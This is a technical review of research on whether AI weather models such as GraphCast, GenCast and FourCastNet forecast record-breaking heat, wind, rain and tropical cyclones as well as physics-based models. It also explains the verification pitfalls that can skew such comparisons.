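Three of the researchers behind the heatwave study then helped to run a much larger test. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in April, looked for every broken record on land outside Antarctica. They set a separate record for each grid point $s$ and calendar month $m$, using ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

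$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t\,\in\,\text{month } m,\;1979\text{–}2017} x_{s,t}$$

Here $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature or wind speed at time $t$. Any higher value in the test year counts as a record, so an unusually mild January day can be a heat record. Cold records use the minimum instead. With 244,450 grid points and twelve months, even one year gives a large sample. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

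Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and Pangu-Weather also beat HRES for wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap at short lead times. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018, a year with different El Niño conditions. The pattern also held when they kept only the largest exceedance per month at each grid point, and when they replaced calendar months with a moving 31-day window.

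The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its previous extreme. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In their view, the networks interpolate between weather patterns in their training data, while the equations in a physics-based model still apply beyond the old record. They didn't test AI ensembles, but expected them to have similar problems because they are trained on the same data.

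Zhang and colleagues' main comparison verified the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They repeated it using HRES-fc0 for all models and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. HRES was again more accurate, although Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year and should have helped it. They also raised and lowered the forecasts to test whether GraphCast was merely forecasting records too rarely. When GraphCast and HRES predicted the same share of records, HRES still had fewer false alarms.

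### The forecaster's dilemma

The main objection to the April result is that it selects cases by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster gains by predicting catastrophe every time, because nobody checks the false alarms. Honest forecasts also look too mild. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that evaluates its sales forecast after selling out of strawberries by midday. On such days the forecast will usually have been too low, even if it is perfectly calibrated over the year.

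A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let $Y$ be the temperature anomaly, meaning the departure from normal, and split it into a predictable part $m$ and an unpredictable part $e$. A perfect forecast of the conditional mean is then $m$. Suppose that it explains 90% of the variance and that both parts follow bell curves. On days when the anomaly turns out to be $y$, the average forecast is

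$$E[m \mid Y=y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\,y = 0.9\,y$$

The forecast has no upper limit, but it still falls short by 10% of the anomaly, which is 0.5°C on a day 5°C above normal and 1.5°C on a day 15°C above normal. Grouping the days by forecast instead would show no bias, because days forecast to be 13.5°C above normal are, on average, 13.5°C above normal.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't assume bell curves. For a given state of knowledge, an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above any given threshold, and raising the threshold never shrinks the shortfall. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found therefore don't prove that there is a cap.

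But selection doesn't explain why HRES did better. A perfect physics-based model would forecast one possible course of the weather, $m + e'$, whose random part $e'$ is independent of the real weather's random part $e$. On days 15°C above normal, it too would forecast 13.5°C above normal on average, so selecting records would make both models look too mild. Its RMSE on those days would still be higher than that of the mean forecast, because $e'$ adds scatter. HRES might have done better because it forecasts extremes too often, which this kind of test rewards. Alternatively, the reference might resemble HRES, or the AI models might really be worse.

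Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran a check that avoids it. They compared errors in cases where both HRES and operational GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again had the smaller errors. This is a fair way to choose cases, but it left far fewer of them, and the check covered only one AI model. It also excluded every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, and those misses matter most for warnings.

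### Scores that count false alarms

A better remedy is to score every day, including the days when no record falls, and to look only at the part of the forecast beyond the record. The Brier score does this for the probability $p$ of a record:

$$\mathrm{BS} = (p-o)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold-weighted CRPS also takes account of how far beyond the record the temperature goes. It is the ordinary CRPS with everything below the record $t$ left out:

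$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

This amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every threshold above the record. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 38°C. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | twCRPS if it reaches 42°C | twCRPS if it reaches 38°C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
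| 30% chance of 42°C, 70% chance of 38°C | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Certainly 42°C | 0 | 2 | 1.40 |
| Certainly 38°C | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score. Someone who looked only at the days when the record fell would choose the alarmist one.

Both scores are meant for probabilities, while HRES and GraphCast give single values. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose second author led the April study, therefore begins with a threshold-weighted squared error. It compares HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on forecasts for 2022, using HRES-fc0 as the reference for all four.

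When they scored only the observed records, HRES generally won at every lead time, as it had in April. With the threshold-weighted error it did worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was usually best. The forecasts and the events were the same in both rankings. The number of misses and false alarms, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, helps to explain the change:

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false | Wind records forecast per record observed |
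|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For heat, HRES caught more records but forecast about 50% more than occurred. Part of its advantage in April may therefore have come from over-forecasting, which improves a model's score when only the extremes that occurred are counted (the forecaster's dilemma). For wind, however, HRES forecast about the right number of records. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather missed more wind records and were wrong more often when they forecast one, so they did worse than HRES however misses are weighed against false alarms. Aurora rarely forecast wind records and was more reliable when it did, but it missed nine in ten.

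The threshold-weighted error is also biased, because it penalizes false alarms more than misses of the same size. If the record is 40°C, forecasting 39°C when the temperature reaches 41°C adds 1 point to the error, while forecasting 41°C when it reaches only 39°C adds 3. This asymmetry follows from designing the score around the conditional mean. Biegert and colleagues warn that the ratio is unrelated to the real consequences of misses and false alarms. A city that fears deaths from an unannounced heatwave would probably want misses penalized more.

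They also scored each model separately on how well it distinguished likely records from unlikely ones and on how well the values it gave matched what happened. The four models were similar on the first measure, with Pangu-Weather a little behind. Most of the difference between them came from the second, which statistical correction can improve.

Several of the same researchers had tried such a correction in June. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned each single forecast into a distribution based on what had happened after similar forecasts. If a place often reached 41°C after a forecast of 37°C, the corrected forecast gave 41°C a substantial probability. The method's only rule is that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower distribution. They scored the results for 2020 against ERA5 with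 the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records at every lead time and for every variable they tried, including pressure and precipitation.

This score measures potential performance, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year they scored. The method can give probability only to values that appear in its fitting data, so the 2020 distributions could include that year's records, which a forecaster in January 2020 would not have had. In a stricter test, they fitted the correction for Pangu-Weather and HRES to data from 2018 and 2019. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of conditions, but the gap between potential and actual scores generally widened towards the extremes.

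The June result also doesn't rule out a soft cap, because a model that shrank every extreme but kept them in the right order would score just as well. It does show that GraphCast's forecasts contain useful information about records, even if nobody should take the predicted values at face value. When the October study applied the same score to 2022 with HRES-fc0 as the reference, HRES was best at short lead times and lost its consistent lead only at longer ones.

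### Ensembles on record heat

AI ensembles can be tested more directly because they produce their own probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 (the FGN model) and operational GenCast with the IFS ensemble on the heat records of 2022. They defined records much as Zhang and colleagues had, but separately for each time of day, so that unusually hot nights also counted.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the observed records lay above every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. This statistic is also calculated only from days when records were broken, so an ensemble can improve it by being too hot or too wide. After statistical correction with EMOS, the IFS ensemble had the lowest share, 9–16%, but it overestimated the probability of records by a factor of about 1.4.

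The Brier score is better evidence because it penalizes that. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected IFS ensemble, GenCast 21% better and the corrected IFS ensemble 14% better. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results. The advantage was largest over Asia, at more than 30% for WeatherNext 2, but in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes GenCast was only 1–2% ahead.

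In the heatwave of July 2022, for example, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than any IFS member had forecast, both 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly GenCast's, still gave substantial probability to values near the one that occurred. In Brussels, their early forecasts were too hot and later ones were closer, while the IFS ensemble was too cool throughout. A single event is weak evidence, but this one agrees with the statistics for the year.

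### Past the record by a wide margin

A heat record can fall by a tenth of a degree, which hardly tests extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured how deep each record went:

$$d = \frac{x-r}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the new value, $r$ is the old record and $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year. If a place's August maxima typically vary by 2°C, a depth of 2 means beating the record by 4°C. They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) against the IFS ensemble on weather from 2022, using a coarse 1.5-degree grid.

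For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as records got deeper, whereas it should have shrunk if a soft cap dominated these models. At a lead time of two days, with ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better at a depth of 2.

Much of that gain came from days when such extreme heat did not occur. The IFS ensemble overestimated the probability of heat at a depth of 2 by a factor of about eight, so a model could beat it by issuing fewer false alarms. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days without a record. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it gives little evidence of whether a model can predict the worst heat. Only 28 combinations of grid point and time reached a depth of 2, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave.

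The results for cold are more convincing on this point. There were 203 cases at a depth of 2, and all four AI ensembles scored better than the IFS ensemble on the events themselves at a lead time of two days. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS on them was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the IFS ensemble.

The advantage eroded for wind. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble at the old record, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. At ten days and a depth of 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. Overall, WeatherNext 2 overestimated the probability of such winds about fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with a cap on its forecasts.

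### Which records really fell?

All these results depend on which dataset researchers treat as the truth, and the two usual choices often disagree about records. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model with a much finer grid, so it shows more local detail over mountains and along coasts. Because researchers take the old records from ERA5, some of the "new records" in HRES-fc0 only reflect differences between the two datasets.

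Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the deterministic models of the April study to see how much this mattered. They took two-day forecasts for 2020, picked out the records in ERA5 and calculated the RMSE on those same cases twice:

| Model | Heat error against ERA5 (°C) | Heat error against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind error against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind error against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
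| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, HRES moves from last to first even though the forecasts and events are the same. Cold records show the same reversal. For heat, the reversal persists when the comparison is limited to cases where both HRES and the AI model forecast a record. Zhang and colleagues' check against the forecaster's dilemma used only HRES-fc0, so it is inconclusive for heat.

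HRES probably has an advantage when scored against HRES-fc0 because the same model produces both at the same resolution. The difference between a single run and an average, described earlier, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If HRES were just one random possibility, it should be above the ensemble mean about half the time, even on record days. But Wessel and colleagues found it above the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, which suggests that HRES shares something systematic with the reference.

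This doesn't refute the April study, because its operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from the same analyses as HRES and still did worse. The choice of reference also doesn't explain the wind results, where HRES has the lowest error on observed records in both columns. One possible cause is the averaging of wind directions described earlier. On wind records that both HRES and an AI model had forecast, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, so their main problem seems to be failing to forecast the record at all.

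AI ensembles tend to do best against the data they were trained on. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS ensemble against HRES-fc0 near the old heat record, though they mostly did better when the record was broken by a wider margin. WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast, which were fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, have the reverse problem. Against ERA5, their Brier scores for heat records were worse than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours, when it is night over most land, and better at 84 hours. Most of their losses came from giving a high probability to records that appear in HRES-fc0 but not in ERA5.

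Weather station readings can help settle the dispute, because neither AI ensemble trained on them directly, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 take them in. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was better than the IFS ensemble's by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast's was better by 7% and 16%. These margins are smaller than when forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0, but they are the strongest evidence in the dispute, and they favour the AI models. Heat records are still hard to predict, since about half of those at the stations were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble.

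### What the dispute has settled

Zhang and colleagues were right about the raw output of deterministic AI models. A warning service that relied on GraphCast or Aurora to forecast records would miss most of them, including nearly all the wind records. Their broader claim, that AI models fail when weather goes beyond the historical range, doesn't fit the ensemble results for heat and cold. Wessel and colleagues say their findings don't rule out limits to extrapolation. They show only that any such limits didn't make AI forecasts of record heat in 2022 worse than those of the leading physics-based ensemble.

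Neither side has tested extrapolation in a strict sense. A temperature that is new for London in July is ordinary in Madrid, so a network trained on the whole globe may have learned from other places how to predict it. Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by withholding a whole class of storms from the training data.

The evidence also comes from very few years, with the April study using 2018 and 2020 and both ensemble studies using 2022. The tests include hundreds of thousands of broken records, but a single weather system can break records at many neighbouring grid points. The confidence intervals in both the April study and the October study by Biegert and colleagues do not account for this, because they treat the errors as independent. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble, which could narrow the gap. Nearly all the tests concern temperature and wind at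 fixed hours on a grid, so they can miss the afternoon peak and the strongest gusts. None of these studies has compared the ensembles' wind forecasts with station readings, although wind is where the case against the AI models is strongest.

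## Can a model forecast a kind of event missing from its training data?

A once-in-100-years storm has a 1% chance of striking a given place in any one year. The chance that 40 years go by without one is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, 1979 to 2017, so at roughly two places in three its training data should contain no local example of such a storm. For a once-in-1,000-years storm, the figure is 96%. (The calculation treats the years as independent and the climate as steady, which is only roughly right.)

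A short training record is less of a handicap for a model that learns from the whole globe, because a storm missing from one place's record may have happened elsewhere. Over 40 years, 100 places far enough apart to have unrelated weather should have about 40 once-in-100-years storms between them, and a network could learn from all 40.

Climate scientists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the observed record. A storm can be a gray swan for one city but have many counterparts elsewhere in the training data. A storm with no counterpart anywhere is a much harder test for a model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a November review, points out that the label "record-breaking" hides this difference. Storms with no counterpart are so rare that researchers have to create the harder test themselves.

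### Training without strong cyclones

One way to test this is to remove a kind of event from the training data and see whether the model can still forecast it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, which takes much less computing to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Even so, each version took about seven days to train on four graphics processors. They trained 25 versions, using five training sets with five random starting points for each.

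They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm strengthens. In ERA5, cyclones below about 988 hPa are roughly Category 3 or above, and those below 970 hPa are roughly Category 5, the top of the scale.

| Version | Data removed (1979–2015) | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter, sparing all strong cyclones | Much like Full |
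| noTC | Every global snapshot with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | Strengthening stalls at about 980 hPa |
| noWP | Snapshots with such low pressure in the tropical western Pacific | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| noNA | Snapshots with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

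The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all Full and Rand forecasts took Lee below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every noTC forecast weakened the storm at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When forecasts started after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, noTC typically weakened the storm back towards the range in its training data. Sun and colleagues consider this the worst type of error for a warning service, because the forecast shows a moderate storm and nothing in it suggests a mistake.

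The usual scores wouldn't have revealed the problem, because noTC matched the other versions on global and tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

noTC's training data included many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls. Winter storms grow from temperature contrasts and can have low pressure with light winds. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help noWP, because they work in the same way as those in the western Pacific. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms tested, noWP did about as well as Full.

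Sun and colleagues suggest that noWP and noNA performed worse than Full because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. This explains the western Pacific result better than the North Atlantic one, since the western Pacific supplied about 51% of the cyclones removed from noTC's training data and the North Atlantic only about 9%. Some of what a model learns about cyclones may therefore be specific to one region.

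They also checked a physical balance. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the pressure and wind in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure level, $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ is the speed of the wind circling it, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the Coriolis effect. Full and noTC both broke this balance to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre. The imbalance therefore can't explain why only Full could forecast the strongest storms, and a penalty that enforced the balance might not improve forecasts of gray swans.

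The experiment is the best evidence on extrapolation, but it covers one older deterministic model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for newer models, including most weather foundation models, because those models learn in the same basic way, but they didn't test this. The experiment also required a large extrapolation, from Category 2 to Category 5, whereas a real gray swan might be only slightly stronger than the strongest storm on record. noTC did go slightly past its 988 hPa limit.

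A network can produce values beyond its training data, but this is only useful if it does so when the weather also goes beyond that data, and by about the right amount. A few noTC forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and their values were about to diverge. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) examined more than 1,200 forecasts from four AI models and had to discard three, all from the original FourCastNet, because their winds exceeded 500 knots (about 930 km/h).

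### Dubai's rain and the idea of translocation

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the city's airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and that the wettest station in the country received 259.5 mm in 24 hours.

In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared AI forecasts of the Dubai storm with ERA5 data. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 km across peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right at five days but forecast only about 25 mm. According to the November review, ECMWF's AIFS also forecast the event up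 to eight days ahead. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had forecast the storm fairly accurately too. The Dubai storm therefore gives no reason to prefer AI models, but it shows that GraphCast can forecast about two-thirds more rain than the highest value in its training data for that place.

Sun and colleagues consider two explanations. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker storms in the same place and extends the pattern. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. To see whether translocation was possible, they tracked winter storms between 20°N and 50°N in the training data and left out those that tropical cyclones had influenced. Many of the remaining storms brought at least as much rain as Dubai's, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The Dubai storm's northward flow of moisture was unprecedented around Dubai but within the range of these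 storms.

This shows that GraphCast's training data contained suitable examples, but not that the model used them. Sun and colleagues also calculated the gradient of GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast near Dubai with respect to every input. The forecast was most sensitive to nearby weather, but it also responded to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They take this as a sign that the model could draw on distant storms during training.

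That argument is weaker. A gradient map shows which parts of today's weather influence a forecast, but reveals little about which past storms shaped the parameters. Sound would travel only about 6,500 km in six hours, so some of the distant influence may be spurious, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Translocation also doesn't require distant influence. GraphCast applies the same trained parameters at every point of its mesh, so what it learns from a storm over Florida can carry over to Dubai even if each point uses only nearby weather.

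Retraining GraphCast without the strong storms from other regions would show whether it relies on them, but Sun and colleagues judged this too expensive. For now, the best evidence for translocation comes from the versions of FourCastNet that learned about cyclones in one ocean from those in another. Translocation could also explain why the AI ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues kept their lead in forecasting heat and cold far beyond local records.

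The University of Chicago's own account of the Dubai work, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, October 2026), attributes the success to learning from other regions. The Dubai result supports the title only for events that are unprecedented in one region.

### Events unprecedented worldwide

If translocation explains these models' successes, they should fail when nothing comparable has happened anywhere. The noTC experiment fits that prediction. Dubai's rain can't test it, so Sun and colleagues looked at the five wettest storms of the same type in 2020–2023, each with about 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm, even though the training data included totals of up to 126 mm. This evidence suggests that a model needs a comparable event in its training data, but that having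 one doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

Choosing storms by their outcome makes any forecast of an average look too low, which accounts for part of the shortfall. Smoothing is another likely cause. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data for both forecasts, so rarity alone can't explain why the first was low. Sun and colleagues blame spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, and rain has a lot of fine detail. They accept that the smoothing could have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

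Diffusion models such as GenCast already reduce the smoothing in forecasts. The usual way to handle rare events is to give them more weight in training, but this doesn't help with an event that has no examples in the training data.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a second experiment with withheld storms, using StormGen, a model that generates the life cycles of rainstorms. The researchers drew a boundary separating the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the rest. They removed all 96 storms beyond it from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall. Many of these versions crossed the boundary and approached the longest and most intense of the withheld storms.

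This is consistent with the cyclone result, because the task was easier in two ways. The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, while a forecasting model has to predict one from the weather. And a storm could cross the boundary by combining a duration and an intensity that had each appeared separately in training. Still, the StormGen result is a reason not to generalize from FourCastNet's failure to all neural networks.

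### Better tracks, weak winds

Newer models have a much better record on cyclones similar to those in the training data. In October 2026, Chalumeau and colleagues reported tests on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021–2023, they ran versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For the other 53, from 2025, they used archived forecasts from FGN and the operational GenCast, both fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. Every forecast started about 12 hours before the storm's first wind report and ran for 15 days, with 49 or 50 ensemble members.

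The usual track score is the distance between the real storm and the average position in the ensemble. This can mislead when an ensemble splits into groups, as the IFS ensemble did for Typhoon Bualoi, because the average may fall where no member puts the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned the members' positions at each time $t$ into a smooth probability map $\hat{p}_t$ and looked up its value at the storm's real position $y_t$:

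$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \log \hat{p}_t(y_t)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of times scored, and a lower score is better.

| Model | Storms scored | Share with a better track score than the IFS ensemble | Members that produced the storm | Same, IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 106 (2021–2023) | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 (2021–2023) | 58% | 74% | 72% |
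| FGN | 41 (2025) | about 90% | 79% | 66% |
| Operational GenCast | 41 (2025) | 78% | 78% | 66% |

FGN's lead is large, but the test includes only storms that formed, so it can't penalise false alarms. It also leaves out 12 of the 2025 storms because at least one model had too few ensemble members that contained the storm. Other tests rank the models differently. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, a January 2026 benchmark in which the US physics-based ensemble forecast storm tracks better than the AI ensembles did.

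Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence that a model can forecast gray swans. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are ordinary even when the storm is extreme, which is why noTC could follow Category 5 storms whose strength it couldn't forecast. Intensity is the harder test, and FGN and GenCast did worse on it than the IFS ensemble. Both underestimated peak winds relative to HRES-fc0 at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Averaging across the ensemble can't have caused the underestimate, because Chalumeau and colleagues took each member's maximum wind before averaging.

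The AI models got other aspects of the storms right. They placed the strongest winds more accurately than the IFS ensemble did when "strongest" was defined relative to each model's own forecasts. In their forecasts, stronger winds also went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in the reference, HRES-fc0. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for HRES-fc0.

The first AI models also forecast cyclone tracks better than intensity. DeMaria and colleagues tested four of them on the northern hemisphere's cyclones of May to November 2023. The models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models, but their intensity errors were larger than those of the simplest statistical forecasts, which use only the storm's current state and the typical behaviour of past storms. In the AI forecasts, storms nearly always weakened, mostly within the first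 24 hours.

### How much of the weakness comes from ERA5?

Cyclones in ERA5 are too weak, partly because of its grid. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, explain that ERA5 gives an average wind for each grid cell, about 28 km across at the equator. A cyclone's official intensity is the highest one-minute wind at any point in the storm, and in a compact hurricane the strongest winds can occupy a band narrower than a cell. Reanalyses also underestimate cyclone winds by more than their coarse grids would account for, though central pressure is somewhat more accurate.

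Models trained on ERA5 reproduce its weak cyclone winds, and the cyclones in FGN and GenCast still resembled ERA5's after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0. The resemblance seems to be left over from pre-training. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove pre-training was the cause, and they had no version of either model that differed only in its training data.

ERA5's weak winds can't explain the noTC failure, though, because every version of FourCastNet was trained on ERA5 and tested on storms as ERA5 represents them. Weak reference data is a separate problem from missing examples, and it is easier to fix. Gomez and colleagues trained small models on observed cyclone intensities to correct forecasts from Pangu-Weather and a later FourCastNet. The corrected forecasts were accurate and well calibrated up to five days ahead. Even a linear correction drew useful information from the forecasts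 beyond what the starting state contained, so the AI models had evidently predicted something about how strong each storm would become, even though their raw winds were wrong. But the correction also learns from past storms, so it isn't guaranteed to work for one stronger than any of them.

### The Gray Swan Factory

If a model needs examples of a kind of event, researchers could try to make them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and search for a small change in the earlier weather that would have turned it into a disaster. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and came ashore in Canada. They looked for a change that would make it behave like Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and hit the US East Coast.

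They used NeuralGCM because a program can work backwards through it to calculate gradients. Each round begins with a 48-hour forecast from the ERA5 state of 22 September. The program calculates a loss, finds how the loss would respond to each starting value, adjusts the starting state slightly and runs the forecast again. This is gradient descent applied to the weather instead of the parameters, as in the earlier work on GraphCast's starting state. The loss is

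$$J = (x_G - g)^2 + \frac{\alpha_i}{N}\sum(\mathbf{x}_T-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_T)^2 + \frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum(\mathbf{x}_G^{+}-\mathbf{x}_G)^2$$

In the first term, $x_G$ is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa level near Sandy's landfall, and $g$ is a very low target, so the term rewards a deep storm there. The second term penalises changes to the starting temperatures $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_T$ in ERA5. The third penalises sudden changes in the height field during the first hour, which are a sign of noise in the starting state. The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_t$ set the strength of the two penalties, and $N$ is the number of values in each sum.

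Over the first 100 to 200 rounds, the forecast storm moved from Nova Scotia to the target. The remaining rounds, up to 1,000, strengthened it to a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from a trough of low pressure in the jet stream, which the altered weather moved into position to merge with the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes outside the hurricane's surroundings, the storm still reached 954 hPa at the coast. On their own, the changes around the hurricane did little except delay it. Four other hurricanes, treated the same way, also became stronger than Sandy.

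The result depends on how much change the user allows. A penalty $\alpha_i$ five times as strong gave 940 hPa, and no penalty gave 896 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal describe the setting as arbitrary, so 919 hPa isn't an estimate of the lowest pressure Fiona could have reached.

The forecast alone can't show that such a storm is physically possible, because gradient descent will exploit an error in the model as readily as a real property of the atmosphere. Hakim and Agrawal reran the altered starting state in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned parts were trained separately, and the storm still reached 927 and 929 hPa. This is encouraging, but the versions share a design and both learned from ERA5. Even the finest has a grid of 0.7 degrees, too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. In the version used for the search, Fiona's pressure in the unaltered forecast was about 985–990 hPa most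 of the time, while the real storm's was about 930–935 hPa. The jet stream may therefore have seemed important only because the model's hurricane was too blurred to have much effect.

The most convincing check would be to run the altered weather in a high-resolution physics-based model that represents the storm's core. Hakim and Agrawal call for this, and for searches with other differentiable models. If the storm appeared only in NeuralGCM, it would probably be an artefact.

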